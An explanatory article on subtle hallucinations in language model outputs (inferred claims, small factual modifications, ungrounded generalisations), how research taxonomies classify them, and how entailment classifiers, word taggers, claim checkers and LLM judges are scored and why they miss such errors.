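# Subtle hallucinations in language model outputs and why detectors miss them

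## What a subtle hallucination is and how detection is measured

In work on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), a hallucination is content in a model's output that its source contradicts or does not support. The source is the document or set of retrieved passages that the output is supposed to follow, such as a news article the model summarises or the company files it uses to answer an employee's question. When a model has no source to follow, a hallucination is false content. Some hallucinations are obvious to anyone who compares the output with its source. A subtle hallucination is plausible, close to the source in wording or topic, and easy to overlook. Detectors, the programs that look for hallucinations, also miss many subtle ones.

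### Faithful and factual

A statement is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. A statement can be one without the other. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that claims "water has a smell". A summary that says "water is odorless" is factual but unfaithful to the passage, while one that repeats the passage's claim is faithful but not factual.

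Real cases are usually milder. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes a BBC article about the London mayoral race that never mentions the year of the election. One model's summary added "2016", which was correct. But when annotators checked machine summaries of 500 articles, more than 90% of the material that the models had added from outside the article was wrong. The share may well be different for current models than for those 2020 systems. Maynez and colleagues accepted true additions that improve a summary. But a detector that has only the source cannot tell a true addition from a false one, which is a practical reason to judge faithfulness first and check truth separately.

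### Entailment and the three verdicts

A source is usually said to support a statement if it entails the statement. A text entails a statement if the statement is true in every possible world in which the text is true (*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, 2026). In natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging entailment, the text is called the premise and the statement the hypothesis. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) gives the three standard labels. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, contradicts it if the hypothesis is definitely incorrect, and is neutral towards it otherwise. For example, the premise that a woman is talking on the phone next to a dog entails that a woman is on the phone, contradicts that she is sleeping, and is neutral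 on whether she is walking her dog (Poliak, *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, 2020).

For a summary or an answer, the same labels classify each statement as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or absent from it. Contradicted and absent statements are both hallucinations. Work on detection often calls them "conflict" and "baseless" respectively, as *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) does. An absent statement counts as a hallucination even if it is true. In another of Poliak's examples, the premise is that Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the hypothesis is that he is a Wimbledon champion. The hypothesis is true, but the premise does not entail it.

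A model can reason from its source without hallucinating, so a supported statement need not match the source word for word. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes putting "According to the source" in front of a statement and asking whether a reader would agree. In its example, a short passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968, but not his age at the time. "According to the source, he was 25" still passes the test, because 25 is the only age consistent with those dates.

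The strict definition of entailment leaves no room for doubt, but in practice NLI researchers have always used a looser one. Poliak quotes the guidelines of an early NLI dataset, which told annotators to accept an inference that was "very probable (but not completely certain)". Havaldar and colleagues want models to go further and count what a speaker implies as entailed. If Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie replies that she is too tired, a model should conclude that Sophie would rather not go. This looser standard is sensible for following a conversation, but it causes problems in checking a summary, where a likely guess presented as fact is one of the errors to be caught. Such an error is called an inferred claim, a statement that a reader might conclude from the source but that the source neither states nor implies with certainty.

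### An invented example

Suppose that a ship operator publishes the following notice. The ship, the outbreak and the notice are invented.

> 12 March. One hundred people aboard have fallen ill. Most of them had eaten at the buffet. Tests are under way.

Here are five sentences that a model might write when asked to summarise it.

| Sentence in the summary | Verdict | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| On 12 March the operator reported that 100 people aboard had fallen ill. | Supported | Faithful sentence |
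| Two passengers died in an engine-room fire. | Absent | Gross fabrication |
| The buffet made 100 people ill. | Absent | Inferred claim |
| On 21 March the operator reported that 100 people aboard had fallen ill. | Contradicted | Small factual modification |
| People who ate at the buffet fell ill. | Absent | Ungrounded generalisation |

Anyone who has the notice would catch the error about the fire. The other three errors use the notice's own words and stay on its topic, and each can be missed for a different reason.

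The sentence that blames the buffet gives a cause, but the operator gave none. A virus that spreads from person to person could have led to the same notice. Psychologists who study memory check whether a text states something or only suggests it by adding a denial with "but" and seeing whether the result still makes sense. "Most of them had eaten at the buffet, but the buffet did not make them ill" makes sense, so the notice only suggests the cause. Readers tend to infer it anyway. In *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* (Maraver, Lapa and colleagues, 2021), participants saw 60 sentences such as "the karate champion hit the cinder block" and were later asked to supply the missing verb. Participants told only to pay attention gave the inference ("broke") 46% of the time and the original verb or a synonym 25% of the time. Readers seem especially likely to infer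 causes. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023), participants were told that one thing "is associated with" a higher risk of another, with made-up words so that nobody could draw on background knowledge. When asked which caused which, they picked the first thing as the cause in 87% of their answers. The preference persisted in a further study that also offered a third factor as the explanation.

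The wrong date swaps two digits. (It counts as contradicted if it is read as the date of the same report, as any reader would read it.) The error is easy to miss because everything around it is right, and a reader who recognises the gist does not check each part. The classic demonstration is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", to which most people answer "two", although the story is about Noah. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave 98 students 20 altered questions each. The students answered nearly half of them as if nothing were wrong, even though "can't say" was always an option. Some of this was ignorance, since other students from the same pool had known only about 70% of the facts involved. But it also matters how similar the substitute is to the original. In earlier experiments that Speckmann and Unkelbach review,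 the effect disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

The generalisation about people who ate at the buffet is the hardest of the three to judge. The notice describes only the diners who fell ill. It would still be accurate if 80 of 2,000 diners had fallen ill and the other 96% were fine. The problem is easy to miss because the sentence doesn't specify "some" or "most". It is faithful if it means "some people who ate at the buffet", but not if it means diners in general. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, had 432 people rate one-sentence research findings. Participants took an unquantified present-tense version ("statins reduce the risk") to apply more broadly than the same finding in the past tense or with a hedge. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the unquantified sentences as broader still than laypeople did, which is a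 reason for caution about using a language model as the checker.

A careful checker with the notice in view should do better than the people in these experiments, who had no source open, but even specialists make mistakes. Bao and colleagues employed 11 annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, and gave them a tool that highlighted the related sentences in the source. In the first round, before the annotators had discussed their disagreements, their agreement was in places no better than chance.

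Some of that disagreement comes from oversight and some from the definition itself. To cover the grey area, Bao and colleagues added the labels "questionable", for cases on which reasonable people differ, and "benign", for unsupported additions that a reader would accept or welcome. Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to the yes-or-no definition altogether. One of his examples is a basketball report in which Marc Gasol leads the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would call the sentence a hallucination because it leads readers to believe something untrue. That seems right, but a checker that takes each statement alone would find no error.

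Even researchers who use yes-or-no labels draw the line in different places. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes instructions to label a summary sentence unfaithful if it contains new information or an unsupported inference, or if the case is doubtful. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) has a rule for answers that annotators compare with a reference answer. It requires an explicit contradiction or a specific false detail, so a claim doesn't fail just because it is missing from the reference. Under the rule for summaries, "the buffet made 100 people ill" fails because it is an unsupported inference. Under the rule for answers, with the notice as the reference, it would pass unless someone could show that the buffet was not to blame. Each rule makes sense for its own task, but a detector's score under one is weak evidence of its score under the other.

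### What a detector takes in and gives out

A detector takes an output, usually together with its source, and returns a verdict. Some detectors are LLM judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether an output is supported. The judge prompt in *Averaging Bias* is typical. It includes the source document and one sentence from a summary, and instructs the model to answer 1 if the sentence is faithful and 0 if it is not. Other detectors are smaller models trained for NLI. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that takes the source as the premise and the output so far as the hypothesis, computes the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, and accepts the text if that probability is above 0.5.

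Detectors differ in how much text they judge at once. Suppose the summary of the ship's notice reads: "On 21 March the operator reported that 100 people aboard had fallen ill. Most of them had eaten at the buffet." An answer-level detector returns a single verdict and should flag the whole text. A claim-level detector first splits the text into statements it can check one at a time (the report came out on 21 March; 100 people fell ill; most of them had eaten at the buffet) and should flag only the first. A span-level detector should mark just the wrong words, "21 March".

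A marked span carries more information than a verdict on the whole answer because it shows where the error is, and it can always be converted into such a verdict, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*. But claim-level results depend on how the answer is split into claims. If the splitter produces "100 people fell ill" and drops an incorrect date, the error is lost before anything is checked. Span-level results depend on where annotators place the boundaries. Three annotators can find the same mistake and mark it as "21", "21 March" and "On 21 March". Belikova and Rykov found that when two annotators marked the same text differently, one marking lay entirely inside the other in 22% of pairs. They also show a single prediction whose score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the unit of annotation and its scoring formula.

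### Recall, precision and F1

A detector can miss a hallucination by accepting an unfaithful passage, or raise a false alarm by flagging a faithful one. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, so each miss lowers it. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are hallucinations, so each false alarm lowers it.

Say that a set of summaries contains 200 claims, of which 20 are hallucinations. A detector flags 16 claims, and 12 of those flags are right. It has missed 8 hallucinations and raised 4 false alarms. Recall is 12/20, or 60%, and precision is 12/16, or 75%. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean:

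F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything (perfect recall, low precision) or by flagging only the claim it rates most likely to be false. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is much easier to score well on. The detector in the example gets 188 of 200 claims right, or 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would still get 90%.

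F1 also depends on which class it is computed for. Harary and colleagues compute it for the unfaithful class, as in the calculation above. For the faithful class, the same verdicts would give an F1 of about 0.97, because faithful claims are plentiful and mostly easy. Results also depend on the detector's threshold. If a detector accepts a claim only when the probability of entailment is above 0.8 rather than 0.5, it will flag more claims, usually catching more hallucinations but also raising more false alarms.

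These figures don't depend on how hard the errors were to spot. Suppose 10 of the 20 hallucinations were gross fabrications like the engine-room fire and 10 were subtle, and the detector caught all the gross ones and 2 of the subtle ones. Its overall recall would still be 60%, but its recall on the subtle errors would be 20%.

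## The kinds of subtle hallucination and how researchers sort them

To measure recall on subtle errors separately, researchers have to label which errors are subtle, and preferably what kind each is. The kinds in the ship example (inferred claim, small factual modification, ungrounded generalisation) come from Harary and colleagues, who wanted to know what their detector was missing.

### An error analysis and four prompts

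The detector judges a text while another model is still writing it. To train an early version, Harary and colleagues took unfaithful machine-written summaries and had GPT-4 mark the first unsupported word or phrase in each. They then tried the detector on part of *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 texts by six language models in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. When they read a subset of the predictions, they found that the detector repeatedly struggled with claims inferred without explicit support, slight changes to factual details, and general statements with too little grounding in the source.

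They gave no counts, so we can't tell which kind was most common or whether some failures fitted none of the kinds. They printed only one example, a summary in which three women are charged with trying to join ISIS when the source gives that charge for only one. This is a thin basis for a classification, and it comes from a single small detector. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists similar errors, including slight alterations to numbers or dates and wrong conclusions from correct premises, among those that many existing metrics cannot detect.

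Harary and colleagues sorted the finished detector's mistakes by cause rather than by kind. They examined 30 passages it had wrongly accepted and 30 it had wrongly flagged, although in two of each 30 the annotators' label was wrong and the detector's verdict was reasonable. A third of the wrongly accepted passages shared much of their wording or structure with the source. For just over half, the researchers could name no particular reason for the mistake. The most common false alarms, 43% of them, were statements that the source supported only by implication. The early version had also had trouble with inference, accepting inferences that the source did not support.

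To fill the gaps in the early version, they had an OpenAI model write new training examples. Each of their four prompts asks for a summary of two to four sentences that contains one "subtle and believable hallucination", with tags around the wrong phrase and nothing else. The prompts differ in the error they ask for:

- an inference that the document does not state but that sounds plausible and is hard to detect;
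- a misreported minor detail, such as a date or count;
- an emotional or symbolic interpretation that the document does not directly support but that is believable in context;
- a single inaccurate generalisation that combines several facts.

Training on the results helped the detector, but the prompts don't quite match the error analysis. They include emotional interpretation, which was not among the failures the researchers reported. The generalisation prompt covers only claims that merge several facts. "People who ate at the buffet fell ill" overgeneralises from a single fact, that most of the sick had eaten there, so a model that followed the prompt might never produce a similar error.

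### Conflict or baseless, evident or subtle

Niu and colleagues sorted the errors in RAGTruth differently. Their annotators gave each hallucination one of four labels, based on both how it relates to the source and how obvious it is.

| | Evident | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict** | Directly contradicts or opposes the source. Easy to verify without much context. Often a clear factual error, a misspelled name or an incorrect number. | Departs from the source in a way that alters its intended meaning. Often swaps in a term with different implications or severity. |
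| **Baseless** | Adds information that the source does not substantiate, such as hypothetical or fabricated details. | Goes beyond the source with inferred details, insights or sentiments. May rest on subjective assumptions or common norms. |

An error that these definitions class as evident can still be easy to overlook. Incorrect numbers count as evident conflicts because a checker who has found the right line can see the mismatch without using judgement, but finding that line is often hard. In one of their examples, a passage about 3D ultrasounds recommends having the scan between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks as the range for the best pictures. Both ranges are in the same sentence of the source, and the error is labelled an evident conflict. In the ship example, "21 March" for "12 March"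 would get the same label.

Anyone who studied small factual modifications through RAGTruth's subtle classes would therefore miss most of them and have little text to study. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* reports that subtle conflicts make up 339 of about 49,000 hallucinated characters in the RAGTruth data it uses, or less than 1%.

The subtle baseless class fits inferred claims better, although it groups them with sentiments. But when Niu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges in one test with these labels, their prompt defined baseless information as "not substantiated by or inferred from" the source. A judge that applied this definition literally would accept an inferred detail that the annotators had marked as a hallucination.

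### Classes for what went wrong

Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*, looked at summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. Professional linguistic annotators explained in writing what was wrong with each unfaithful sentence, and the researchers used the explanations to extend an earlier scheme for short dialogues. The result has seven classes, and four of them are for errors that are often subtle:

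- **Reasoning error.** The summary draws a wrong inference from evidence that is in the source, for example by adding up figures incorrectly or linking two things that the source does not link.
- **Stating opinion as fact.** The source gives a claim as someone's opinion, and the summary gives it as fact.
- **Tense or modality error.** The verb changes in time or certainty. In one summary a judge "has allowed" students to graduate, but the ruling only could allow it.
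- **Nuanced meaning shift.** A paraphrase has a different sense from the original, as when a trial is set to "begin" on Monday rather than resume.

The other classes are extrinsic information (new content that the source cannot verify), mis-referencing (a property or event from the source attached to the wrong entity) and contradiction (an outright reversal through a negation or an antonym). A sentence can belong to several classes. After four practice rounds, the annotators' agreement on the classes reached a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

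A nuanced meaning shift is a matter of degree, since almost every paraphrase changes the meaning a little. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) has a similar class called "changed meaning", and every language model tested as a judge performed poorly on it. The paper suggests that the models accepted changes in meaning that the annotators, who applied a "moderately harsh" standard, did not.

The reasoning class also fits inferred claims imperfectly, because it requires the inference to be wrong, and "the buffet made 100 people ill" may be right. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) has a better class, "circumstantial inference", for conclusions that a model draws from circumstantial rather than direct evidence in a conversation. The paper also argues for sometimes allowing these inferences. People who talk to each other leave out what they both know, so a summary that never filled a gap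 would misrepresent many conversations. That argument is weaker for a ship's notice, whose readers may know nothing else about the outbreak.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has a longer list of eleven categories, but it is less detailed about subtle errors. Four categories cover errors about the world: a misremembered fact, a faulty combination of facts, an invented entity, and an invented claim about a real entity. Two cover outputs that do the wrong task or ignore a requirement, and two cover outputs that contradict themselves or have an incoherent structure. The other three are contradiction with the input, baseless information, and information omission.

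Their scheme does offer a clear test for telling conflict from baseless content: a claim counts as a contradiction only if the input alone can refute it. Even so, Xu and colleagues found that their trained detector confused neighbouring categories, such as contradicting the input and contradicting an earlier part of the output.

### How the schemes line up

The table gives the nearest class in each scheme. Belikova and Rykov compared many more schemes and concluded that such correspondences are many-to-many, so a table like this cannot convert counts from one benchmark into another.

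| Kind | RAGTruth | TofuEval | HAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred claim | Subtle baseless | Reasoning error or extrinsic information | Baseless information |
| Small factual modification | Evident conflict for numbers and names, subtle conflict for shifts in wording | Mis-referencing, tense or modality error, nuanced meaning shift | Contradiction with input |
| Ungrounded generalisation | No class of its own; often subtle baseless | No class of its own; reasoning error or nuanced meaning shift | No category of its own; often baseless information |
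| Emotional or symbolic interpretation | Subtle baseless | No class of its own; extrinsic information | No category of its own; baseless information |

A wrong date does not clearly fit any of TofuEval's error categories. It is neither a negation nor an antonym, and it counts as mis-referencing only if the source gives that date for something else.

None of the three schemes has a class for generalisations, but some others do. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written reviews of scientific papers, takes nine broad categories from earlier work, including "overgeneralization" and "false concatenation". *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) separates "overclaim", a claim that isn't universally valid, from "conflation of facts", which merges distinct pieces of information into a misleading whole. The distinction is useful because either error can produce an ungrounded generalisation.

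### What does not fit

Emotional and symbolic interpretations are best treated separately. Suppose a summary of the ship's notice adds "The outbreak left passengers feeling betrayed." Interviews with the passengers could show whether this is true, so it is an inferred claim about a feeling. But it is hard to say what evidence would settle a claim like "The outbreak marks the end of an era for cruises." Only sentences of this second type, which give the events a meaning that the source does not, might form a fourth kind of subtle hallucination.

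*PFME* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has a similar class for subjective statements, which evidence can neither support nor refute and whose subjectivity comes from the model itself. In practice, it identifies them by superlatives, words of totality, and adjectives such as "heartbreaking". These cues would catch "the worst outbreak imaginable", but probably not the sentence about the end of an era, which contains none of them.

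A more common problem in practice may be lost attribution. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about up to 300 documents on the legal battle over banning TikTok in the United States. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained hallucinations. The researchers tried to sort these with an existing scheme that has classes for errors such as misstated numbers and wrong times, but almost all of them fell under "miscellaneous". Some confidently described a document in ways its text didn't support, for example by saying that an article was "written for a general audience". Others presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers.

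By contrast, Tang and colleagues gave their annotators an "other" class, and it stayed empty. This is probably because they built their classes from explanations of the same errors they were going to sort, while Hagar and colleagues applied an existing scheme to a new task. The TikTok study covered one topic and one person did all the sorting, so it does not establish how common lost attribution is, but it suggests that counting errors with someone else's categories can hide the most frequent one.

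Some subtle errors are plausible fabrications. In one RAGTruth example, a customer review praises a restaurant's happy hour without saying when it is, and the model writes that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. The annotators labeled this "subtle baseless" because the hours follow a common norm. The review gave no hours for the model to alter, and no reader could infer them from it. The invented hours are easy to overlook only because they are so ordinary.

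### Questions for classifying a case

Researchers can sort most cases by asking five questions in this order. The check for whether a small edit would repair the sentence comes from Deng and colleagues, who use it to separate a wrong word from a wrong premise.

1. Does the source state the sentence, or does it follow with certainty from what the source states? Then it is faithful.
2. Does the sentence apply something to more people, cases, times or places than the source does? Then it is an ungrounded generalisation.
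3. Would it become faithful if one detail went back to what the source states or entails? Then it is a small factual modification. Qualifiers and attributions count as details.
4. Would a reader of the source think it a likely conclusion? Then it is an inferred claim.
5. Could any evidence settle it? If not, it is an interpretation. If so, it is a fabrication, whether plausible or gross.

The question about scope has to come before the question about details. Otherwise, "people who ate at the buffet fell ill" would count as a modification, because adding "some" at the start would correct it.

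Researchers disagree most about what should pass at the first step. Tang and colleagues accept additions that are everyday common sense. Niu and colleagues count an addition as a hallucination even if it may well be true, but give it an extra label so that others can decide differently. That label applies to 1,928 of the 14,289 hallucinated spans in RAGTruth, or 13.5%. One of their examples of a subtle baseless error is an output that says "cooked onions" when the source recipe for mashed potatoes mentions only onions.

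One of TofuEval's examples is a good test of the later questions. A summary gives 300,000 as the total job cuts planned by General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler. The source gives cuts of 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000, which total 100,000. The summary sentence covers the same three companies as the source, so it is not a generalisation. Changing one number corrects it, so it is a small factual modification. TofuEval labels it a reasoning error, which is also right because that label describes how the mistake came about. The label matters less for a detector than the absence of "100,000" from the source, which means the detector has to add the three figures to find the correct total.

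Another restaurant review in RAGTruth is harder to classify. The reviewer had trouble finding a table because "this place is crowded all the time", and the model writes that the restaurant is "located in a crowded area". Modification seems the better label, because the output no longer claims that the restaurant itself is crowded, and a small edit would correct it. One could also argue for generalisation, since the output might be extending the crowd from the restaurant to the whole neighbourhood. The claim's relation to the source is also open to dispute. The annotators labelled it a subtle conflict, but nothing in the review rules out a crowded area, so the claim would be baseless by the test that Xu and colleagues apply.

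### Where the kinds overlap

Dropping the word "may" can produce any of the three main kinds. Suppose the ship's operator issues three more statements, and a model removes the uncertainty from each.

| Operator's statement | Summary | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The ship may return to port on Friday. | The ship will return to port on Friday. | Small factual modification |
| The buffet may be the cause. | The buffet is the cause. | Small factual modification and inferred claim |
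| The infection may cause a fever. | The infection causes a fever. | Ungrounded generalisation, if only some patients get one |

Under these questions, the buffet error is a modification, because restoring "may" repairs the sentence. But a reader would be inclined to draw the same conclusion as the summary, so a detector may accept it. The statement about the fever can mean either that some patients get a fever or that doctors do not yet know whether the infection causes fever at all. On the second reading, the summary has changed the certainty but not the scope. All three summaries would be modality errors in TofuEval, and a missing "may" could also count as an omission in HAD.

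The sensible way to handle such cases is to allow more than one label, as Tang and colleagues did. If annotators must choose only one, they mostly end up disagreeing about what to call an error rather than whether it is one. *HalluScope* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, sorts hallucinations into twelve types. Three annotators each checked 100 of its test examples. They usually agreed on whether a passage was hallucinated but sometimes differed on the type.

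This kind of disagreement has little effect on a detector's overall score, but it can considerably change the score for a single type of hallucination. Suppose a detector catches 10 of 20 generalisations, a recall of 50%. If other annotators would have classed five of the 20 as inferred claims, its recall on the remaining 15 could range from 33%, if it had caught all five, to 67%, if it had caught none.

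## How detectors reach a verdict and how much they miss

A detector can compare an output with its source, compare it with other outputs from the same model for the same request, or examine signals from inside the model as it generates the text. Only the first method tests faithfulness directly. The other two measure how consistent or confident the model is, on the theory that consistency and confidence drop when a model makes things up. A near-true error can get past all three methods, for different reasons.

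### Entailment classifiers

Entailment classifiers, the NLI models introduced earlier, score how well the source supports a text on a scale from 0 to 1, but they differ in how much text they score at a time. MiniCheck, which was trained on synthetic data, scores one sentence at a time (Huang and Lane, *SHAM-Bench*, 2026). Vectara's HHEM scores a whole answer at once. In *RT4CHART* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave HHEM the full source and the full answer, and counted any score below 0.5, Vectara's recommended threshold, as a hallucination.

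One score for a whole answer can hide a bad claim. Suppose an answer about the ship's outbreak makes ten claims. Checked separately, nine are faithful and would each score 0.95, while the tenth, that the buffet made 100 people ill, would score 0.05. The mean is 0.86, so a detector that averages the scores would accept the answer, while one that uses the lowest score would reject it. A whole-answer classifier ought to reject it too, because a source entails an answer only if it entails every claim in it. If the ten scores were independent probabilities, the chance that the source supports all ten claims would be about 0.03. But a classifier learns its scores from examples, and it probably treats an answer that is 90% right much more like a supported answer than an unsupported one.

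Checking single sentences avoids most of this dilution, but a false sentence can still resemble the source. Harary and colleagues give the example of a news report about a man who enlisted in the US Army, which ended his enlistment two weeks before he was due to start basic training. MiniCheck accepted the sentence "A US Army veteran has been arrested". The man had enlisted and was arrested, but he never served, so "veteran" is a wrong inference.

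Harary and colleagues attributed a third of the 30 missed hallucinations they examined to surface similarity with the source. (They call these misses "false positives" because they count entailment as the positive class.) This is weak evidence that similar wording causes misses, because they did not compare the misses with the hallucinations that the detector caught. If those shared just as much wording with their sources, the similarity would not explain the misses.

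### Why F1 scores from different test sets don't compare

Harary and colleagues tested MiniCheck and their own detector, MiniTruePrefixes, on text cut off at arbitrary points, often mid-sentence. A fragment counts as faithful if some sensible ending would turn it into a statement that the source supports. One test set, SummEditsPrefixes, comes from news summaries that a language model had altered in one place. The other, RAGTruthPrefixes, comes from the machine-written summaries in RAGTruth. MiniCheck's F1 for detecting unfaithful fragments was 72.9 on SummEditsPrefixes and 33.3 on RAGTruthPrefixes. MiniTruePrefixes scored 78.1 and 47.6.

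It would be natural to conclude that the errors models make on their own are far harder to catch than errors someone has planted. But the test sets differ in how much of the text is unfaithful. In SummEditsPrefixes it is exactly half of 8,910 fragments, and in RAGTruthPrefixes it is 16,395 of 210,678, or about 8%. The share matters because false alarms come from faithful text. Here is what happens to a detector that always catches 60% of the unfaithful items and wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones:

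| Per 1,000 items | 50% unfaithful | 8% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful items | 500 | 80 |
| Unfaithful items caught | 300 | 48 |
| Faithful items flagged | 25 | 46 |
| Precision | 92% | 51% |
| F1 | 73 | 55 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, yet its F1 falls by 18 points.

Harary and colleagues also report F1 for the faithful class. With two F1 scores and the number of items in each class, one can work back to the recall and the false alarm rate, which do not depend on the share of unfaithful text in this way:

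| Test set | Detector | F1 (unfaithful) | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEditsPrefixes | MiniCheck | 72.9 | 67% | 17% |
| SummEditsPrefixes | MiniTruePrefixes | 78.1 | 72% | 12% |
| RAGTruthPrefixes | MiniCheck | 33.3 | 57% | 16% |
| RAGTruthPrefixes | MiniTruePrefixes | 47.6 | 53% | 6% |

MiniCheck caught fewer errors on RAGTruthPrefixes than on SummEditsPrefixes, but most of its 40-point drop comes from the different shares of unfaithful text in the two datasets. With the same recall and false alarm rate as on SummEditsPrefixes, it would still have scored only about 36. MiniTruePrefixes caught slightly fewer hallucinations than MiniCheck on RAGTruthPrefixes, but scored 14 points higher because it raised far fewer false alarms. Both missed more than 40% of the unfaithful fragments. MiniCheck's developers trained it on complete claims, so testing it on fragments probably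 puts it at a disadvantage.

### Word-level taggers

A word-level tagger takes the source and the output together and labels each word, or piece of a word, as part of a hallucination or not. Neighbouring flagged words form a span. Because each word gets its own label, correct claims elsewhere in the output do not offset a wrong one.

The best-known tagger for answers based on retrieved documents is LettuceDetect, a classifier built on the language model ModernBERT. Its developers trained it on the human labels in RAGTruth, so what it flags depends on what those annotators tended to mark. If they often left a certain kind of error unmarked, the tagger was trained to treat such errors as correct text.

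Yu and colleagues give a possible example. A news report describes Turkey as the easiest place from which to enter Syria and join ISIS. A model's summary describes it as "a common route to Syria for joining the terrorist group", but the easiest route isn't necessarily a common one. Neither RAGTruth's annotators nor LettuceDetect marked anything in this summary.

Taggers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. Huang and Lane combined six human-annotated datasets and scored detectors word by word. LettuceDetect reached an F1 of 0.83 on RAGTruth's question answering but only 0.20 on biographies, for which the researchers had retrieved reference material from the web. The share of hallucinated words cannot explain this drop, because it was higher in the biographies (23%) than in the question answering (4%), and a higher share should make a high F1 easier to reach. GPT-5-mini, which was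 given only a prompt, scored lower than LettuceDetect on the familiar question answering (0.60) but much higher on the biographies (0.53).

### Claim-by-claim checking

A claim-by-claim checker splits the output into claims, looks for evidence on each one in the source, gives each a verdict, and combines the verdicts. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example of an answer about a free trial. The source contradicts the answer's claims that the policy applies to all users and that verification is not required. It supports the claims that the trial lasts 14 days and that verified new users can extend it once by seven days. It contains nothing about priority email support, which the answer says the trial includes.

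As the first section explained, splitting a response into claims can lose a wrong date or miss a false impression that the claims create together. Splitting can also create an error, for example by turning "the buffet may be the cause" into "the buffet is the cause". The evidence for a claim can also be spread across the source. The claim about the seven-day extension follows from three separate sentences, so a checker that looked at the source a few lines at a time would wrongly reject it.

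After a text is split into claims, a classifier or language model still judges each one, with the same weaknesses as before. Yu and colleagues report that their claim-by-claim checker may accept a firm statement where the source has a hedged one, if both cover the same topic. Splitting therefore does little to help catch a missing "may" unless the model judging the claims rejects those stated with more certainty than the source.

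Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose that a checker wrongly flags 5% of faithful claims and rejects any answer with a flagged claim. If its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40% of faithful answers that contain ten claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Allowing one flagged claim per answer would lower that figure, but the checker would then accept an answer whose only flagged claim is a real, subtle error.

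### LLM judges

An LLM judge, which sometimes writes out its reasoning before its verdict, can handle paraphrase and arithmetic that a small classifier gets wrong. But how much support it requires for a claim depends on its prompt and training, and if it requires too little, it accepts inferred claims.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with "decision models", which generate no text and only return a probability for each of a set of fixed verdicts. The test on faithfulness to a source used 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, of which annotators had marked 943 as hallucinated. Three of the six judges came out almost level in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated answers flagged and the share of other answers accepted. All three scored between 82.5% and 82.7%, but they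 made very different mistakes:

| Judge | Hallucinated answers missed | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| jev (decision model) | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| Perplexity Decider (decision model) | 31.5% | 3.2% |

GPT-6 Sol's low miss rate applies only to answers in which a human annotator had already noticed an error. Its false alarm rate is also hard to interpret, because the annotators may have missed errors. When Yu and colleagues relabelled RAGTruth's evaluation answers, they found hallucinations in 676 that had originally been marked as having none. Some of the roughly 500 answers counted as GPT-6 Sol's false alarms therefore probably contain subtle errors that the annotators overlooked, and the strictest judge may be better than these figures suggest.

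Strong judges can also disagree sharply. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the same 1,000 summaries written by a small model. GPT-5.2 found no hallucinations, while Claude found them in 25.5% of the summaries. Without knowing which judge had given which verdict, five human annotators then reviewed a sample of 100 summaries on which the judges differed, and agreed with Claude in 84% of cases. GPT-5.2 had given high faithfulness scores even to summaries with minor factual inconsistencies.

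Smaller judges make mistakes on single sentences too. *Averaging Bias* compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. These figures combine misses and false alarms, and some disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes.

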